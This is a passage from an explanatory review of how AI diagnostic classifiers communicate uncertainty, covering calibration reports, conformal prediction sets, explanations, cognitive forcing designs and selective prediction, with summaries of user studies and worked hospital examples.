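A report based on test results could supply the missing numbers. It should first state which version of the classifier the hospital tested, where and when, on which patients and with which scanners. Results from one hospital would be misleading at another, and results from before a change of scanner might no longer apply. The report should also give the frequency of each disease among the test cases, because a "pneumonia" answer becomes less reliable when pneumonia is rarer.

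Next should come the accuracy in each band of confidence. Suppose hospital B tests 280 scans, including the 200 displayed at 95%:

| Average displayed confidence | Scans | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 74–85% |
| – no earlier lung surgery | 150 | 130 | 87% | 80–91% |
| – earlier lung surgery | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46–72% |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 57–80% |
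| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34–74% |

The intervals show how far chance could have moved the results. The classifier is clearly overconfident at 95%, but 20 scans are too few to show whether it is overconfident at 60%. The standard error is also larger when the value is close to 50%, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains.

Any reliability diagram in the report should also show the number of cases in each band, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says most papers leave out. The report should state how the bands were chosen, because *Calibrate* (2022) shows that this choice can drastically change the diagram.

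The report should cover discrimination as well as calibration. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) plots the confidence scores of right and wrong answers separately, which makes a cluster of confident errors easy to see.

Finally, the report should list known failure conditions, such as diseases missing from the training data or scanners on which the classifier performed badly. It should also list information the classifier doesn't receive. In the pneumonia example, telling the doctor "this estimate does not take symptoms into account" might help more than a small improvement in calibration.

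Researchers have tested few of these items with users. Overall accuracy is the most familiar, but telling users about it does not ensure that they rely on the AI sensibly. In Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle study, students knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet only about half of their answers were right after they saw its advice. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on the AI more when they were given any accuracy figure, even 50% on a task with two possible answers.

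Another display in Cao and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment comes closest to testing accuracy by confidence band. People read, for example, that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign. They switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher, but they still gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 12 of 21 cases. The wording may have contributed, since a reader could easily take it to mean a 51% chance.

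None of these experiments showed users intervals, subgroup results, details of the test site or a list of failure conditions. A busy clinician may never open a report containing this information, but the hospital could still use it to decide which scores need a second reader. That would not require every user to interpret the percentages correctly.

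## Do other ways of showing uncertainty work better than a score?

A confidence score describes only one answer. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 60%" learns that the classifier may be wrong, but not which other diagnoses to consider or what makes the prediction uncertain. Some designers show a list of possible answers instead, name the source of the uncertainty, or add an explanation. Others make users commit to an answer before they see the classifier's advice.

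### Building a conformal prediction set

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible labels that contains the true label at a chosen average rate. Split conformal prediction, the usual way to produce these lists, needs only a trained classifier and some labelled cases held out of its training. Suppose a hospital has nine held-out scans with confirmed diagnoses and wants its lists to contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time.

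1. For each scan, subtract the softmax share of the true diagnosis from one. The result, the conformal score, is high when the classifier gave the truth little support. If the nine shares are 97%, 93%, 90%, 85%, 76%, 64%, 52%, 30% and 8%, the scores run from 0.03 to 0.92.
2. Find the threshold. With *n* held-out cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, it is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
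3. For a new scan, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. Here, that means every diagnosis with a share of at least 30%.

| New scan | Pneumonia | Healthy | Tumour | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | Pneumonia |
| Ambiguous | 55% | 35% | 10% | Pneumonia, healthy |
| Very ambiguous | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

The calculation uses ten instead of nine because it also counts the new scan's score. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Eight of those places are at or below the threshold, so the list has an 80% chance of containing the true diagnosis. Taking 80% of nine, which is 7.2, and rounding down to the seventh score would have given only a 70% chance. For lists with a 95% chance, the hospital would need at least 19 scans. With fewer,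 the formula gives a position beyond the end of the ranking, so every list has to include every diagnosis.

Conformal prediction does not require a well-calibrated classifier. Bellotti and Zhao (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* that the method includes the correct label at its target rate whatever the quality of the classifier's scores, but that poor scores produce long lists of possible labels.

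### What the guarantee covers

If $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for a new case and $Y_{n+1}$ is its true label, the guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label. The probability in the formula is an average over both new cases and the possible choices of held-out cases. A hospital chooses its held-out cases only once, so its actual coverage depends on which ones it gets. The standard deviation of that coverage is about 12 percentage points with nine held-out scans and about 1.3 points with 1,000.

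The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that the set on the screen contains the true diagnosis. The set for the very ambiguous scan lists all three diagnoses, so it is certain to contain the true one if the patient has one of them, even though the hospital's target was 80%. If the overall rate is 80%, sets with fewer labels must therefore be right less than 80% of the time. As with confidence scores, the rate can be lower for some groups, such as patients with earlier lung surgery.

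Even specialists sometimes misread the guarantee as a statement about one person, as they do with calibrated scores. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D, and write that there is a 95% probability he has one of the two.

The ranking argument works only if the held-out cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A new scanner can break this condition. If the true diagnosis falls below the 30% threshold on 40% of scans from the new machine, coverage is 60%, but the display still shows 80%. A disease that isn't on the classifier's list can never appear in a set. Prediction sets therefore share the main weakness of temperature scaling. Bellotti and Zhao advise developers to test actual coverage, since programming errors can also invalidate the guarantee.

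A prediction set can have good coverage and still mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave each image. It reports that the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too.

### Conformal sets and fixed-length lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people online for three tasks. Participants identified an object from a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of list included the right answer, so the main difference was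 that conformal sets were longer when the classifier was less sure.

The next table gives the gains in accuracy from conformal sets in standard deviations. All of them were statistically significant.

| Task | Labels per set, on average | Gain over no help | Gain over the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three answers. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. A follow-up with the same classifier used a less efficient method that raised the average set size to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

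These results show that people do better with a list of varying length than with a fixed list of three, but no group saw a single answer with a confidence score. That comparison matters because the emotion classifier's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it than they did with the sets, and the same was true of the name task. On the object task, people with sets did better overall than the classifier alone, but worse than people without help on several objects the classifier recognised poorly, such as buckets and bandages.

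People chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage implied, for example 95% of the time when that coverage was 94%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may make it clearer when to trust them. But the match in rates doesn't show that people chose answers outside the set in the right cases. Participants also learned the correct answer after every case, which few clinicians do. The sets made participants significantly faster only on the name task.

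### Easy and difficult images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared a confidence score with other displays. The researchers recruited 600 people, 150 for each of four conditions, and analysed 599. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from about 1,000 labels. One group had no AI, another saw the classifier's top answer with its confidence score, a third saw the top ten answers with scores, and the fourth saw a conformal set with a 95% target and no scores. Four of the photographs resembled the training data, while artificial blur, snow or frost made the other 12 out-of-distribution.

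Sets did no better than the simpler displays on easy photographs. On easy distorted photographs, accuracy was 79.5% with sets, 85.7% with the top ten answers and 89.6% with a single answer and its score. All three displays always included the right label on these photographs, so a longer list only gave people more wrong labels to choose from. On hard undistorted photographs with relatively short sets, accuracy was 74.2% with sets and 55.6% with a single answer, but the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring displays overlapped.

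The results for hard distorted photographs were more favourable to sets:

| Average set length | No AI | Top answer and score | Top ten and scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

When the AI gave a single wrong answer with a score, people were less accurate than with no AI, which is strong evidence of overreliance. Sets did not cause this drop, although in the second row people were no more accurate with them than with no AI.

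The advantage came at least partly from what each display contained. In the first row, the classifier's top answer was wrong for all ten test photographs, while the sets contained the right label for nine of them. The sets did equally well in the second row, where the top answer was right only once. These photographs were also a favourable selection. Coverage was around 80% across other samples of distorted images, well below the 95% target. Sets might have helped less on such a sample, and the display would not have shown that coverage had fallen. Participants took about 20 minutes on average, slightly longer with sets or the top ten answers than with a single answer or no AI.

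Some systems let users choose only from the prediction set. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which this rule made people more accurate than letting them choose freely. The rule is risky when coverage may have fallen. If a hospital's sets contain the true diagnosis only 80% of the time, a doctor who is right 90% of the time on her own can be right at most 80% of the time under the rule.

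### How should a user act on a set?

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman et al., 2025) argues that for most users there is no single correct way to use a prediction set. A doctor who already knew exactly how scans relate to diseases would learn nothing from the set. A doctor who knew only how often each disease occurs with each possible set could work out the best decision from that, but she would be ignoring the scan, so there would be little reason to put her in charge. Real users have some knowledge of their own and a coverage figure, which doesn't determine how they should combine it with what they know.

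Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a one-half chance of being healthy, a one-third chance of pneumonia and a one-sixth chance of a tumour. The 95% set contains pneumonia and tumour. She could reasonably use it in several ways:

- She could keep her own odds and share 95% between the two diagnoses. Pneumonia then gets 63%, tumour 32% and healthy 5%.
- She could rule out everything else and treat the two as equally likely.
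- She could ignore probabilities and guard against the worst outcome in the set.

If she must choose which disease to investigate first, and a delay is one and a half times as harmful for a tumour as for pneumonia, she would start with pneumonia under the first method and with the tumour under the other two. The first method also assumes that the possible sets never overlap, which is generally false. Hullman and colleagues identify an exception, citing a proof that someone who knows only the set and its coverage, and who wants the best protection against bad outcomes, should choose the action whose worst result within the set is least harmful. This rule may suit some medical decisions, but it could lead a cautious doctor to order invasive tests whenever a set includes a serious disease.

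A calibrated probability is easier to use than a set of possible labels because the doctor can multiply it by the harm of each outcome. But this advantage disappears if she has information the model lacks, such as the symptoms in the earlier pneumonia example. The argument therefore supports testing how people use sets more than it supports preferring scores. A set can still save effort as a shortlist, especially when there are hundreds of labels. It is much less useful when there are only two, because a set containing both shows only that the classification is uncertain.

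### Naming the source of uncertainty

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty could help users decide what to do next. If a scan is blurred, the uncertainty is aleatoric. A specialist may be unsure what the same image shows, so a repeat scan would help more than the specialist's opinion. If a disease was rare in the classifier's training data, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a specialist may still recognise the disease. Users therefore have more reason to overrule the classifier when its uncertainty is epistemic.

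People seem to have done the reverse in an experiment reported in *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026). The 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. Telling them about either type of uncertainty made them rely on its predictions less than participants who were told about neither, but aleatoric uncertainty had the stronger effect. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, adds that low uncertainty of either type raised trust compared with a bare prediction, while high uncertainty lowered it.

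People responded sensibly to the amount of uncertainty, but perhaps not to its source. "The data are noisy" may sound like a bigger problem than "the model has seen few similar cases". The reported effects are on how much people relied on the AI, so they don't show whether people rejected more wrong predictions than right ones. As with the rent estimates, the results may not carry over to choosing a diagnosis.

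Clinicians may find the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty easier to use. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes a survey about AI that prescribes drugs, in which clinicians read one scenario for each type without being told the technical names. In the survey, 59.8% said the two scenarios required fundamentally different reviews. For the aleatoric case, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the AI to give no recommendation. For the epistemic case, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. These are stated preferences about tidy scenarios, and real cases often mix the two types. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) points to both noisy biomarker measurements and patient records with missing visits.

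### Explaining the answer

An explanation might help users spot a wrong answer, but it can also make the answer more persuasive. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then revised their percentages. The advice was right about 73% of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the model's medical reasoning.

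In this study, "accuracy" means the percentage a student finally gave to the right drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised accuracy overall, by 3.3 percentage points. The written explanations in Xu and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment had a similar two-sided effect on lay people.

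The students' first answers help separate overreliance from underreliance. Among students who started with the right drug and received wrong advice, accuracy was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Among those who started with a wrong drug and received right advice, accuracy was 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one. Explanations therefore increased overreliance and reduced underreliance by about 14 points each.

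Like exaggerated confidence, this helps only where the AI is more accurate than the user. If explanations changed the reader's chance of a right answer by the same amounts in the two-hospital example, she would correct about 2.6 more of her errors at hospital A and make about 1.3 new ones, but at hospital B she would correct about 2.2 more and make about 5.2 new ones.

Khanna and colleagues also varied the format of the AI's advice. Some students saw one recommended drug, while others saw the AI's top two, with percentages such as 70% and 30%.

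| Display | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs and percentages | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs and percentages, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

They conclude that percentages made explanations more harmful, because adding an explanation lowered accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without. This is right about the effect of adding an explanation but misleading about the display as a whole. Students who saw both percentages and an explanation were still more accurate on wrong advice than students who saw one drug with an explanation. The explanation removed some of the protection seen with percentages, and some of that protection may have come from the second drug, which was sometimes the right one, rather than from the percentages.

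The effort of checking an AI's answer may partly explain why explanations so rarely expose errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A doctor can quickly compare a quoted blood test with the patient's record, but to check a claim that a shadow looks like pneumonia, she has to read the scan again.

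Breaking the advice into parts has a similar limit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people chose correctly between following and overriding an AI in 61.8% of cases when they saw only its overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of data, along with explanations. The improvement came from following the AI more often, which helped because most of the overridden advice was correct. People got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

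Designers can also explain the uncertainty instead of the answer. In the blood-cell study, such explanations had mixed effects on experts' confidence when the classifier was confidently wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a larger comparison. People's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict, and 5.78 with neither. Neither confidence nor self-rated reliance on the AI differed significantly. Both measures are self-reports, which can miss real changes in behaviour, as happened in the city-photograph experiment.

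### Answering before seeing the advice

If people accept advice because checking it takes effort, a system can require some of that effort before it shows the advice. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them on Mechanical Turk, with 199 people in the final analysis. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

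In one forcing design, people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these displays also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure.

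| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think first clearly reduced overreliance, although people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. But it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore also seem to have increased underreliance.

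The result is for all three designs combined. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that an initial answer works better than a delay. Adding a confidence score to an ordinary display made no significant difference. However, the score appeared only when the AI was unsure, and the comparison may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary displays (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half of the sample that more enjoys difficult thinking. It fell from 50% to 37% in the other half, but that drop could be due to chance.

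Evidence from professional tasks is mixed. Seeing the AI's suggestion first made even the physicians in the skin-disease study defer to it more, which supports asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The German dermatologists always gave their own rating first and then rejected 90% of the advice that would have corrected them. Committing to an answer may have made them more stubborn, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

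### Choosing between the designs

The designs mostly change how often people follow the AI, and none has reliably helped them tell right advice from wrong in both familiar and unfamiliar settings. The comparisons in the next table come from different tasks with different baselines, so the effect sizes can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Overreliance | Underreliance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
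| Conformal sets | Less harm from wrong top answers on hard distorted images | Probably more on easy images, where people missed right labels | Faster on one of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, slightly slower in Zhang and colleagues' experiment |
| Naming the source of uncertainty | Less reliance overall, but unclear whether on wrong advice | May increase, for the same reason | Little evidence |
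| Explaining the answer | More | Less | More to read |
| Explaining the uncertainty | No clear change | No clear change | More to read |
| Forcing an answer, delay or request first | Less on meals, no improvement in psychiatric risk | Probably slightly more | An extra step or a wait |

A 30-second wait per scan would add half an hour to a day with 60 scans, and making an initial diagnosis for every scan loses much of the time that a hospital may have bought the classifier to save.

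Designers could limit these drawbacks by intervening only in selected cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only where a model that accounts for the AI's uncertainty predicts a substantial benefit. Khanna and colleagues calculate that showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is in its top 15% would be worth more than always showing them. Both proposals rely on the AI's uncertainty estimate to select the cases. At hospital B, where wrong answers have the same high score as right ones, the first proposal would probably leave the errors unchallenged, and the second could add a persuasive explanation to each error.

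## Should the classifier withhold its answer when it is unsure?

In the French larynx study, pathologists sometimes accepted a wrong AI answer despite its low confidence score. If the system had hidden such answers, they could not have misled anyone. The value of this design, called selective prediction or abstention, depends on how well the uncertainty estimate identifies errors and how people handle the cases the system leaves to them.

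### Choosing a threshold

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as one with a confidence score and a threshold. It answers if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage here means the share of cases the classifier answers, whereas for prediction sets it means how often the set contains the true label. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, the error rate among the answers.

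Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 scans with known diagnoses. Staff accept every answer it gives, and a doctor reads the remaining scans without its help.

| Confidence needed to answer | Scans answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Doctor's errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% | 0 | 130 |
| 50% | 950 | 100 | 10.5% | 20 | 120 |
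| 70% | 850 | 60 | 7.1% | 50 | 110 |
| 85% | 700 | 30 | 4.3% | 95 | 125 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 135 | 145 |

A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate on answered cases changes with coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers, across all possible thresholds. Here the error rate falls from 13% when the classifier answers every scan to 2% when it answers half of them. A smaller area under the curve means that the score better separates wrong answers from right ones or that the classifier makes fewer errors.

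If the hospital wants an error rate below 5% among the classifier's answers, it will choose the 85% threshold. But patients would be better off with the 70% threshold, which leads to 15 fewer errors in total. On the 150 scans where the classifier's confidence falls between the two thresholds, it makes 30 errors and the doctor would make 45.

The measured error rate is also uncertain. With 30 errors in 700 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so the test does not show that the 85% threshold meets the target.

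### Why recalibration barely helps

The classifier in the example is right on 870 of the 1,000 scans. If its scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer those 870 without error. Instead, it makes 60 errors in 850 answers. Rabanser and Papernot trace such shortfalls to five sources: ambiguous cases, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, too little data for testing, and practical problems such as imperfect training or distribution shift. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no score can show which of two equally ambiguous scans the classifier got wrong.

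Calibration changes this ranking very little. A correction that keeps all cases in the same order leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged, because the classifier still answers the same 850 scans at 85% coverage. Temperature scaling can reorder some cases, but in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100 it greatly improved calibration and hardly changed the shortfall. Deep ensembles reduced the shortfall most. Histogram binning can make selection worse because it gives all cases in a score band the same value, which leaves the choice among them to chance.

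Calibration still matters if a hospital fixes the threshold as a percentage. If the scores are inflated, a rule that withholds every answer below 85% will let too many cases through, even if the scores rank the cases perfectly from least to most reliable.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of who will read the withheld cases. Learning to defer does. Developers train the system on people's decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it can estimate when a person is more likely than the classifier to be right. For a case *x*, it hands over the decision if

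$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) > P(\text{classifier right} \mid x).$$

Suppose 100 scans all have a confidence score of 80%, and the classifier is right on 80 of them. Half the scans come from patients who have had lung surgery. A doctor would get 45 of these right and the classifier 35. The other half contain faint tumours, and the doctor would get 30 of these right and the classifier 45. A confidence threshold treats all 100 scans alike, which gives 80 right answers if the classifier answers them all and 75 if the doctor does. Sending the doctor only the surgery patients' scans gives 90.

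The gain from deferring comes from the doctor and the classifier being good at different cases. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment, people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases, so dividing the work would have gained little. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that in many studies where AI improved human decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have done better still by always following it. A system that defers should therefore be judged by whether it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

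Learning to defer also needs records of people's own diagnoses, and these can go out of date. A rule fitted to experienced radiologists may send the wrong cases to a new trainee. The estimates for both the person and the classifier may be wrong under distribution shift.

### Clinicians told that the AI had no answer

Simulations of these methods often assume that people who get no answer from the AI will decide as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in any combination, and chose treatments.

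Each clinician first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of certain predictions, most of which were wrong, but still saw the rest. The table covers only the conditions with those mostly wrong predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
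|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosed, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, and the remaining difference from working without AI could be due to chance. A 2026 revision of the paper shows the same pattern, with accuracy of 63% without AI, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them hidden.

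But all of the improvement came from fewer false diagnoses. Clinicians missed about as many conditions when the predictions were hidden as when they were shown wrong predictions. With the predictions hidden, they missed 46% of the conditions present, compared with 39% without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy can therefore remain stable while more conditions go untreated.

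Clinicians always judged the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue might have changed how they judged the later ones. This weakens the comparison between AI and no AI, but not the comparison between the two AI groups.

Wrong predictions seemed to reduce accuracy most among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less medical training than physicians. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw the predictions, and was 66% when the predictions were hidden. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% when they saw the predictions, and was 63% when the predictions were hidden. The study was too small to test these differences between the professions.

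### A nearly ideal way of choosing what to hide

The researchers chose the hidden predictions by hand, using the known diagnoses. They hid 28 of the model's 135 predictions. Only about 10% of those were right, compared with 91% of the other 107. This hid about 25 of the model's 35 errors and only about three of its 100 right answers. Hiding 28 predictions at random would have hidden about seven errors.

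A real uncertainty estimate seldom separates right answers from wrong ones so cleanly. In the earlier example, the 70% threshold withholds 80 right answers to catch 70 wrong ones. Jabbour and colleagues hand-picked the predictions so that they could study people's reactions separately from the quality of the estimate. Their experiment therefore tested selective prediction under favourable conditions, but missed treatments still increased.

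Clinicians in both AI groups also benefited from the predictions that remained visible. In the revised analysis, their diagnostic accuracy on those conditions was 86%, compared with 80% without AI. Weighting the results by the number of predictions of each kind gives an overall accuracy of about 76% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the mostly wrong ones hidden. Hiding predictions therefore adds only about two percentage points over showing them all, even when the choice of which to hide is nearly ideal.

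### What people read into silence

Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition. The researchers tried to prevent this by having clinicians confirm, before seeing any cases with hidden predictions, that the model "may or may not believe" the patient had the condition and that they should judge for themselves. But clinicians may not have remembered this twenty minutes later, or used it when judging the cases.

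Jabbour and colleagues offer two other explanations. Predictions for the other conditions were still on the screen, so those conditions may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases with hidden predictions as slightly harder (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI). The perceived difficulty may have led them to reason more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

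The third explanation fits the results least well. If clinicians had made more errors of every kind, false diagnoses should have increased too, but they fell from 27% to 21%. Clinicians apparently became less willing to diagnose a hidden condition, as the first two explanations predict.

If clinicians did read a hidden prediction as a "no", they were mistaken. The paper's figures imply that about half of the hidden conditions were present, compared with about a third of all the conditions in the study. A hidden prediction was therefore a reason to look harder for the condition. A display could tell clinicians how often the condition had been present in earlier cases where the model deferred, although the study did not test such a message.

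Selective prediction might also make people trust the visible answers more. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* that users who learn that the system hides unreliable predictions may assume the rest are right. Jabbour and colleagues' study showed no sign of this harm, since its two groups were equally accurate on conditions with visible predictions. But only about ten of those 107 predictions were wrong, so the study had little chance of detecting it.

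### Withholding under distribution shift

At hospital B, every answer has 95% confidence, whether it is right or wrong, so any threshold either shows all 40 errors or withholds all 160 right answers. Real shifts are usually less extreme, but they also make it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones with a threshold.

Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system than the training images. In both tests, when the classifiers answered a given share of cases, their accuracy fell further below what a perfect ranking of the cases would have achieved. The classifiers were confidently wrong more often, and withholding answers on the low-scoring cases no longer left mainly easy ones.

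A shift can also make a system withhold almost all its answers. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built an ensemble of five networks that estimates from an ultrasound image how likely a thyroid lump is to be cancerous. If the networks' estimates differ too much, or their average is neither low enough nor high enough, the system sends the image to a radiologist. Otherwise, it suggests whether to do a biopsy.

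The researchers first tested the system on 5,000 held-out images from one collection. It sent 31% to a radiologist and suggested no biopsy for only 14 of the 3,574 cancers. They then fixed the thresholds and applied the system to 614 images from another collection. The AUROC for separating cancers from harmless lumps fell from 0.94 to 0.79, ECE rose from 1.4% to 19.0%, and the system sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist.

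Part of that increase came from the stricter setting Sadib and colleagues used for the second collection, rather than from the shift. Under that setting, only about half of familiar images would pass the check for disagreement. Even so, a system that sends five images in six back for review saves a radiologist little work. Sending more images for review is safer than guessing, but the large calibration error is a reason to distrust the suggestions on the remaining 100 images too.

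More elaborate uncertainty estimates are not always better at finding errors. On the first collection, the disagreement measure that Sadib and colleagues had chosen for their system was worse at ranking errors than a simpler measure based on the ensemble's confidence score. A hospital should compare measures on its own cases before choosing one.

### When hiding advice does more harm than showing it

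Brown and colleagues simulated how hiding unreliable predictions would affect emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. Both used gradient-boosted trees rather than deep networks. A separate model, called an auditor, flagged predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain so that they could be hidden.

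The clinicians' original decisions came from hospital records, but their responses to the AI were simulated. The simulation changed a clinician's decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had. In those cases, it always changed the decision for certain patients, such as the elderly, and 20% of the time for the others. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the patient's outcome.

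| Task and city | AI alone | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Uncertain ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.807 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.916 |

Hiding the AI's uncertain predictions removed nearly all the benefit of using it at triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, but prevented most of the harm at discharge, where the clinicians were better. The combination of clinician and AI beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone only in the Nashville discharge task, by a small margin. In Boston, the hospital would have done better at discharge without the AI.

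Brown and colleagues conclude that hiding predictions helps when the person outperforms the AI, but that showing them all is better when the AI does better. This supports choosing a threshold by the total number of errors, as in the first example, not just by the error rate among the visible answers. However, the simulated clinicians reacted to a hidden prediction as if there had been no AI. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that real clinicians may miss more of the patients who need treatment.

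Hiding predictions could also deprive some groups of the AI's help more often than others, for instance if the model is least certain about a minority that was rare in its training data. Brown and colleagues looked for unequal error rates by race, age and sex. They did not find the kind of disadvantage they had feared, but they call for tests with systematically biased models.

### When nobody is there to take over

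A classifier can most easily withhold its answer when a specialist can read the case a few minutes later. But a pilot whose aircraft is icing up has no time for a second opinion, and a rural clinic may have no specialist at all.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a deep learning system to detect diabetic eye disease. The nurses assessed photographs of the retina before an ophthalmologist reviewed them, but their skill at this varied. If the system withholds its answer, a nurse may therefore be unable to supply one herself.

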